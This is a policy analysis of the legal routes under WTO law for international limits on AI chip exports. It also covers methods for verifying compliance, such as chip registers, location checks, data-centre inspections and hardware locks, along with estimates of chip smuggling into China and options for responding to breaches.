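The main legal defence for export controls is the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) lists these as concerning nuclear materials, trade in arms and in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. If the Security Council ordered limits on AI chips, members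 could apply them without breaching the GATT, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto such an order.

GATT members first dealt with the security exception in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing it export licences. They rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. Some delegates argued that each country must be the final judge of its own security. But *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, cites the dispute in arguing that the exception is not entirely up to the government that invokes it.

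WTO panels have taken the same view since 2019. The first ruling came after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory. Russia won because the panel found that an emergency had existed between the two countries since 2014, according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a commentary on the case. But the panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it understood to include armed conflict and serious international tension. It then asked only whether Russia's security interests were genuine and whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them.

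In 2022 the United States lost the WTO cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs. Third World Network reported that the panels rejected its security defence because it had not acted during an emergency in international relations. Worldwide overcapacity in steel did not qualify as one. Another panel that year rejected the same defence for American rules on labelling goods from Hong Kong. Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* notes that members have adopted only one of the panel reports on the security exception, so the case law is still limited.

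Controls on AI chips would probably be easier to defend than steel tariffs. Selling a chip to a Chinese military laboratory clearly supplies a military establishment, but selling ByteDance a chip to rank videos does not, unless the word "indirectly" covers any technology an army might use. No panel seems to have decided how far that word extends. The emergency defence is also uncertain while the United States and China have a trade truce. The American terms for the H200 weaken that defence further, because a government that allows sales in return for a 25 per cent charge will find it harder to argue that they endanger its security.

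Each participant would also have to show that its own security is at stake. The United States or Japan could point to military rivalry with China. Malaysia would find that harder to show if it had joined mainly to get better access to chips.

### How the United States answers the panels

The United States holds that WTO panels should not review security claims at all. Under its March 2026 proposal, reprinted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would decide for itself whether an emergency exists and what its security requires. A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. The paper argues that such cases are futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its security.

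The proposal would also protect measures the United States dislikes. China, for example, could restrict gallium, declare the restriction essential to its security and face no review. Three-quarters of WTO members would have to vote for the proposal, and in practice all of them would have to agree. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members made no decisions on reform at the October 2026 meeting of the General Council, their main decision-making body.

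In December 2024 the Biden administration suggested a compromise. A member hurt by a security measure could bring a non-violation complaint, arguing that it has lost a benefit it could expect, even though nobody has broken a rule. If it wins, the other side may keep the measure but should offer compensation, such as lower duties on other goods. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports this idea. It would suit tariffs better than export controls, because the benefits that members can expect under the GATT are mostly chances to sell abroad, while a country refused chips has lost a chance to buy.

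For now, the United States can avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. The United States caused this by blocking the appointment of new judges, which it did for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

US allies are more exposed than the United States. China, the EU and Japan have all joined a substitute system in which arbitrators hear appeals, so a dispute between China and either of the others can end in a binding ruling. If China challenged the Dutch controls on lithography machines and won, the EU would have to change them, compensate China or accept retaliation, whereas the United States could ignore a loss on the same legal point.

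### China's complaint against American chip controls

China has challenged the American controls but has not pursued the case. On 12 December 2022, two months after the first restrictions on AI chips, it asked the United States for consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China accused the United States of stretching national security too far. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China claimed breaches of GATT Articles I and XI, of the rules on publishing and administering trade regulations, and of WTO agreements on investment, patents and services.

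Taiwan, whose companies earned 26 per cent of the world's chip revenue in 2021, and Russia both asked to join the talks. The United States accepted Taiwan but turned down Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine (Taipei Times, 2023). In its reply to Taiwan, the Office of the US Trade Representative reserved its position that the WTO cannot settle questions of national security.

A complainant may request a panel after 60 days, but USTR lists the case as pending with no panel, and no later step has become public. The American controls have therefore lasted four years without a test under Article XI. China may see little value in a ruling that the United States would appeal and leave unresolved. Winning could also be awkward for China, which restricts its own exports of gallium and germanium and might need the same exception to defend those restrictions.

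### General exceptions for health and public morals

Article XX may be more suitable for governments that want to limit AI chips because they fear accidents rather than an enemy. It allows measures necessary to protect public morals or human life or health, among other aims. But a member may not apply them in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries in the same position, or use them as a disguised restriction on trade.

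These conditions are hard to meet. In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled on US clean energy tax credits, which favoured American-made products. The United States had argued that the credits protected public morals by promoting action against climate change, but it failed to show that they were necessary for this, according to ABC Color's *EEUU apela y deja en el limbo la disputa con China* (2026), a Paraguayan news report. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October, as The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026) reported, but the United States appealed.

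The closest precedent for chips is the WTO case over China's export quotas on rare earths. China said the quotas were for conservation, but they restricted foreign buyers without comparable limits on Chinese ones. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the quotas in 2014, and China abolished them in January 2015.

A chip agreement would raise the same question. Suppose the participants refuse to export chips for training runs above 10^26 operations because such runs might endanger human life. A panel will probably doubt their reasons if they allow the same runs at home, but they have a serious argument if they ban the runs everywhere, as the MIRI draft would with a much lower limit. The American terms for H200 exports would be hard to justify under Article XX, because they require exporters to show that sales to China will not delay any American order.

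### The waiver for conflict diamonds

WTO members can also agree to waive a rule. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which governments certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebel armies. Its participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, which would ordinarily conflict with Articles I and XI. The waiver protected them from complaints but left open whether the trade ban would have been legal without it. It had an end date, and members have renewed it several times.

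A chip agreement that cut off non-parties would need a very similar waiver. In a formal vote, three-quarters of the members (125 of 166) must approve a waiver. But members nearly always decide by consensus, so a single objection is usually enough to block one.

The diamond scheme targeted rebel groups, was open to any government that adopted its controls, and had the support of the United Nations Security Council. WTO members would be unlikely to reach consensus on a waiver for withholding chips from China, since China would take part in the decision. Consensus would be more plausible for an agreement that China helped to write and that set the same limit for everyone, though India or another sceptical member might still want something in return.

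### Rented computing power

Rented computing power falls under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which restrains export limits much less. It has no equivalent of GATT Article XI. Its market access rules protect foreign companies that want to sell services in a member's territory, not foreign customers who want to buy them there.

If Singapore has promised open access for cloud services, it cannot stop Alibaba from renting computing power to Singaporean companies. But the promise does not oblige Singapore to let a Singaporean data centre serve a developer in Shanghai.

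The GATS also has an MFN rule, which covers all services unless a member has listed an exemption. The developer in Shanghai could argue that it sells AI services abroad, and that Singapore favours the developer's Korean competitors by letting them rent chips. This argument would be new, because the rule protects suppliers and the developer is complaining as a customer. China's 2022 complaint instead relies on Article VI, which requires members to administer their rules on services reasonably and impartially, mainly in sectors where they have promised access. If a claim succeeded, the United States could invoke a security exception that the Cato Institute describes as largely identical to the one for goods.

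The way a government limits rentals therefore affects its legal risk. The American rule of November 2026 works through export licences for chips, so Malaysia could complain under Article XI that the United States is restricting goods bound for Malaysia. If Malaysia instead limited large rentals under its own law, as part of an agreement, no goods would be stopped at a border, and a challenger would have to rely on the weaker rules for services.

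### A treaty that binds only its parties

Governments can also write a chip agreement outside the WTO. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce is a current test of how far they can take this approach. Its supporters asked the General Council in February and December 2025 to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, the annex for agreements that bind only some members, but the Council could not reach consensus.

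*Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2026) announces that 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade decided on 28 March 2026 to go ahead with the agreement without a place in Annex 4. The 66 include China but not the United States or India. The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance, and the participants are aiming for mid-2027. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each of its countries, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. The participants will keep asking for a place in Annex 4.

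Until they get one, the agreement has its own version of the WTO's dispute system. Panels hear complaints, and arbitrators decide appeals, normally within 90 days. The WTO declaration rules out the kind of appeal that now leaves cases unresolved. When a government joins, it can also refuse to apply the agreement to a particular party. A similar clause in a chip agreement could let two rivals accept the same limits towards everyone else without taking on obligations to each other.

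The agreement does not create obligations for outsiders or reduce anybody's existing WTO rights. Its parties can easily accept this limit, because recognising electronic signatures takes nothing away from India. A chip agreement that withheld exports from India would conflict with India's rights under Article XI, and the parties could not remove those rights by signing a treaty among themselves.

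The method works better among the parties, since each can agree to limits on its own imports. In the agreement, they should explicitly commit not to bring WTO complaints against one another over those limits. The legal risk shrinks as more potential complainants join. No country challenged the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties at the GATT or WTO before membership became universal.

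The United States has proposed making this path official. A group of members would apply an "interim plurilateral" for a set period, such as five years, after which the membership would decide whether to add it to Annex 4. Alternatively, the agreement would enter the WTO automatically once its parties accounted for an agreed share of trade in the products. That would end the single-member veto, but members have not adopted it, and the African Group of WTO members reaffirmed its support for consensus the same month. For an agreement that limits supply, the threshold would have to be a share of production instead.

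Governments that want to limit supply to China rely on the security exception, despite the doubts about it, because it is the only route that does not depend on China's consent. They would have more options if the limit applied to every country, including their own.

| Legal route | Consent required | Exposure to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts in each participant's schedule | Participants only | Very low: outsiders benefit |
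| Equal tax on all chip exports | Exporting countries only | Low, but it cannot single out a buyer |
| Security exception, Article XXI | None | Considerable: panels review the claim, though the United States can block a final ruling |
| General exceptions, Article XX | None | High, unless the same limits apply at home |
| United Nations Security Council order | Nine of 15 members and no veto | Very low |
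| Waiver, as for conflict diamonds | Consensus in practice; 125 of 166 members in a vote | Low until the waiver ends |
| Treaty outside the WTO | Its parties only | Low among parties; unchanged towards outsiders |
| Treaty added to Annex 4 | Consensus | Low among parties; outsiders keep their rights unless they also grant a waiver |

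## Checking compliance and answering breaches

Members of an agreement that limits supply need their own ways to check whether the others are complying, because when a restricted server leaves a country without a licence, both seller and buyer want to keep quiet. Tariff cuts need less monitoring, because an exporter who still has to pay the duty will complain.

How hard it is to check compliance depends on what the parties have promised. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) concludes that governments could already verify a deal to share AI chips, as long as the sender tolerates some risk of misuse. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, though five years of serious work would probably make that possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods as deployable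 now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Several of the methods most important to a treaty still need research.

### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors can most easily count AI chips at the few plants that make them. In the notes to its draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent. Probably only two or three plants run the process that most AI chips use. MIRI suggests monitoring memory, processors, packaging, testing and server assembly.

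Counts from several stages of production can be compared. Each H200 carries six stacks of memory. Suppose memory makers report selling 6 million stacks for H200s, while packaging plants report 900,000 finished chips, which need 5.4 million stacks. The missing 600,000 stacks would be enough for another 100,000 chips. Some of these stacks may have failed in packaging or still be in a warehouse, but the companies would have to account for them.

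Production monitoring needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. But the count would have to cover much more than Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reports that the TPUs (Google's AI chips) Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s.

Factory counts would expose commercial secrets, such as the size of each customer's orders and the share of chips that fail, so members might let inspectors report only totals. China would probably also regard Huawei's output as a strategic secret.

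### A register of owners and locations

A register would give every AI chip an identity and record its owner and site until the chip is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Nvidia already fuses secret keys into each H100 at manufacture, and these could help to identify the chip. Ansari rates registers as near-term.

Chips already in use are harder to register because inspectors would depend on owners to declare them. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) at the end of 2025. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because many small centres may be able to train a model together.

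Trade statistics provide an easy way to check the register. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two countries record goods in transit might explain part of it.

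A complete register would also show where armies and intelligence agencies keep their chips. Members could declare those chips as a national total without addresses, but then inspectors could not check the total.

### Checking a chip's location

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server at a known place sends the message, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

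No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. The software version's main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, as Scher and Thiergart point out. They add that protecting the key better needs more research.

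CSET, a Washington think tank, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, which would matter if the two countries had separate allowances. The low accuracy also protects secrets, since the check reveals a chip's district but not its building. Armies may still refuse to connect their chips to an outside server.

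Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps customers show American inspectors which chips they have and where they are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 or H200. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations.

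The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world's stock. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse. Other governments would probably want an international secretariat, not an American company, to hold the data.

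### Inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Ansari also rates inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only about 5,000 chips could take part in a large training run. A country with a million chips could spread them over 200 such sites, and visiting every site monthly would take 2,400 inspections a year.

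Power use and heat can point to sites a country has not declared. But a climate simulation can look much like AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

Inspectors might learn how a company connects and cools its chips, who its customers are and how it guards the building. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between the transparency that proves compliance and the secrecy that states rely on for security. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government may cover sensitive equipment during some inspections. Chip inspectors could similarly count processors without seeing screens or cabling, but they would learn nothing about what the chips were doing.

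### Finding out what the chips are doing

To limit training runs, members need evidence of how chips are used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its jobs, lets a verifier check the log, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and inspectors confirm 95 per cent of them. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could use the remaining 1.08 million hours to carry out

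1.08 million × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

The site would pass if the limit were 10^25 operations, but under the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to confirm almost 97 per cent of its hours. Ten such sites could also combine their unexplained hours into a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

Confirming the log is the hard part. A verifier could repeat a sample of the jobs, but only in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak code or data, and none exists yet. Verifiers could also use software to guess what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a study in which such software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

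Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training with other groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code. But developers are learning to train with less communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, so the limit could still work for some years.

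Evidence about how chips are used exposes the most valuable secrets, including training methods and military applications. A secure area inside a chip could let a developer prove a fact about a job, such as its size, without revealing the rest. The H100 has such an area, but the version Ansari describes cannot yet cover jobs that run on many chips at once, which include every large training run.

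### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would use a security processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would monitor the data going in and out. As well as reporting on the chip, it could count operations, block a job that broke the rules, or stop the chip when a time-limited licence expired. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys or disable itself.

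A simpler proposal is to spread thousands of small locks across the chip, each of which stops working without a valid licence. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari suspects that locks this small leave too little room for protection against tampering.

Such hardware could make a breach harder to commit, but it would come late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough use. If work began in January 2027, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The longer the hardware takes, the more likely China is to be making large numbers of chips without it.

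Governments would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards, and a rival could fear a similar hidden flaw in a security processor. They suggest a joint design, or two processors from rival blocs that must agree before the device works. To catch bad devices, an international body would test perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one would be

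1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

With 5,000 compromised devices, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent. These figures assume that testing a compromised device always reveals the compromise.

Ansari argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, so that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. It does not need to resist every attack. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive. This standard seems right for large training runs but not for model theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model.

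The political objection is harder to answer. If the United States could switch off chips in Brazil, Brazil would depend on American goodwill for as long as it used the chips, not just when it bought them. Licences could require approval from a majority of governments, but no one has worked out a detailed design, and countries with many chips might not accept a majority vote either.

### How many chips have reached China illegally

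Smuggling under existing controls gives some idea of how many chips can escape. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI reached this estimate using two methods. Indictments and news reports describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected cases, and got about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, and got about 700,000. Averaging the two sets of simulations produced the median of 660,000.

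The result depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter does, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, was that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS estimate, so the similarity between the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

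### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair

Under the Trump administration, American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to a government statement quoted in BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The largest case, from March 2026, concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Supermicro. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that more than $510 million worth allegedly went to China. Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of deceiving inspectors, which is a good reason to check the chips' identities as well as count servers.

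Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In October the United States charged the owner of a Californian company over servers worth more than 300 million dollars. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates those shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the chips may have been in use for two years or more before the arrest.

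Few cases have reached a verdict. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven defendants in four American cases, two of whom have pleaded guilty. At $30,000 a chip, $974 million would buy about 32,000 chips, or 7 per cent of the 466,000 that Epoch AI's median estimate implies.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known case in which no one has been charged. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, although Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone there.

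The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected one of Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took over the case. A register that compared imports with installed chips might have prompted questions about missing chips earlier, though it could not have shown where they were.

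The affair became a political scandal in November 2026. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Supporters of stricter chip laws cited the scandal in calling on Congress to act.

### The Chip Security Act

One of those laws is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By early December it was due to go into the same pending defence bill as the MATCH Act, Eastland reported. It would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring stocks.

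Earlier versions of the Chip Security Act indicate how compliance checks might work. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular audits, certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips, or location checks by timed messages. A later committee text set a deadline of one year after the bill became law and applied to chips before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would not have covered chips that stayed where they were.

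Nvidia and other companies objected that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that its text rules out any requirement for a remote off-switch. Nvidia has since imposed its own tracking software, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The security concern remains, and depends on how well companies design the feature.

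In May 2026, the Senate also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to be useful for checking compliance with many kinds of agreement. Rewards need no new hardware and could bring in evidence about unregistered chips.

### What a country could hide under a cap of 50,000 chips

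Suppose an agreement allows a country 50,000 H100s, and chips equal to 5 or 20 per cent of that number go missing unnoticed. A hidden cluster could then have 2,500 or 10,000 chips. The table assumes these chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| | 2,500 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power before cooling | 3.3 megawatts | 13 megawatts |
| Operations in 100 days | 8.6 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
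| Operations in a year | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Time to reach 10^24 operations | 12 days | 3 days |
| Time to reach 5 × 10^26 operations | 16 years | 4 years |

The largest training runs of 2025 probably took around 5 × 10^26 operations, and developers have since built larger clusters. Neither hidden cluster could keep up with them. If the agreement is meant to preserve a lead, even 20 per cent diversion from one country is tolerable.

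It is not tolerable if the agreement sets an absolute limit. The smaller cluster could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in less than two weeks, and in a year it could perform more operations than Belfield estimates for GPT-4.

The example also assumes that one country hides chips for itself. If 20 countries with the same cap each lost 5 per cent to one buyer, that buyer would have another 50,000 chips. Inspectors who considered each country's loss minor could miss a cluster as large as a whole national allowance. They should add up losses across countries and assume that the losses they find are only part of the total. If they usually detect a quarter of diverted chips, finding 3,300 would suggest that about 10,000 more are missing.

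### Answering a breach

Members first have to decide who is responsible. Singapore's police helped American agents inspect Megaspeed, so it would make little sense to punish Singapore just because a company there had lost track of chips. An agreement could hold governments responsible if they refused to investigate, obstructed inspectors or organised the diversion themselves.

| Response | Against a country that imports chips | Against a main supplier |
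|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Useful for errors and smuggling by private companies | Easy to start, but the supplier can refuse to change |
| Withheld supply | Strong for new chips, weak for those already installed | Possible only if others control something it needs |
| Tariffs | Strong if it sells a lot to the other members | Risky if it can retaliate |
| Suspension | Costly for the country if it loses access to chips | Costly for the remaining members too |

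Consultation should have a deadline. If the register shows 5,000 chips missing, the government might have 30 days to find them or let inspectors look. If it does neither, suppliers could withhold the same number of chips from the next delivery, which would keep the penalty proportionate and give the country a reason to cooperate.

A complete halt to supply would hurt a country more each year it lasted. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that missed two years of deliveries would return to a market selling about six times as much computing power. But withholding supply is a poor way to stop a training run that has already begun.

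Tariffs can work quickly, as Japan found in 1987, but they fall on companies that may have had nothing to do with the breach. Members would also need to agree to them beforehand, because a punitive tariff could break WTO rules. The United States alone decides when to use the import restrictions allowed by its November 2026 rule.

### When the violator is a main supplier

One legal decision by a main supplier can do more damage than years of smuggling. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) also estimates that China could buy about a million chips under the American rule of January 2026. Those chips would provide more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that Trump had announced the change on the same day that the Justice Department revealed a major smuggling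 case. The rule broke no agreement because none existed, but it would have been a very large breach of a joint ban on such exports.

If the United States broke the agreement, the other members would have few good ways to respond. They could not withhold Nvidia's chips from the United States. Taiwan could stop making them, South Korea could hold back memory and the Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines, but each would lose a major customer, and all three rely on the United States for their security. Suspending the United States would leave most chip design outside the agreement.

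Smaller suppliers are easier to deter from breaching an agreement. Washington could threaten to withhold the American parts that ASML needs for its machines. Taiwan depends on foreign machines, and South Korea on foreign customers. The threat of being cut off is most credible against suppliers that need one another and least credible against the United States.

The other members could credibly threaten to relax their own limits. If the United States sold China a million chips above the agreed number, the Dutch government could let ASML resume some sales there. The threat would be easy to carry out because ASML would profit. But the sales would also give China more of what the agreement was meant to withhold, so the threat works only if the United States wants the limits to survive.

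Members could avoid this problem by collecting money in advance. They could pool a charge on chip exports, like the one the United States collects on the H200, and pay it back each year to suppliers that kept the rules. A supplier in breach would lose its share without anyone imposing a tariff or stopping a shipment. But the United States would have to let an international body hold the money and judge its conduct, and it has refused to accept such judgments from the WTO.
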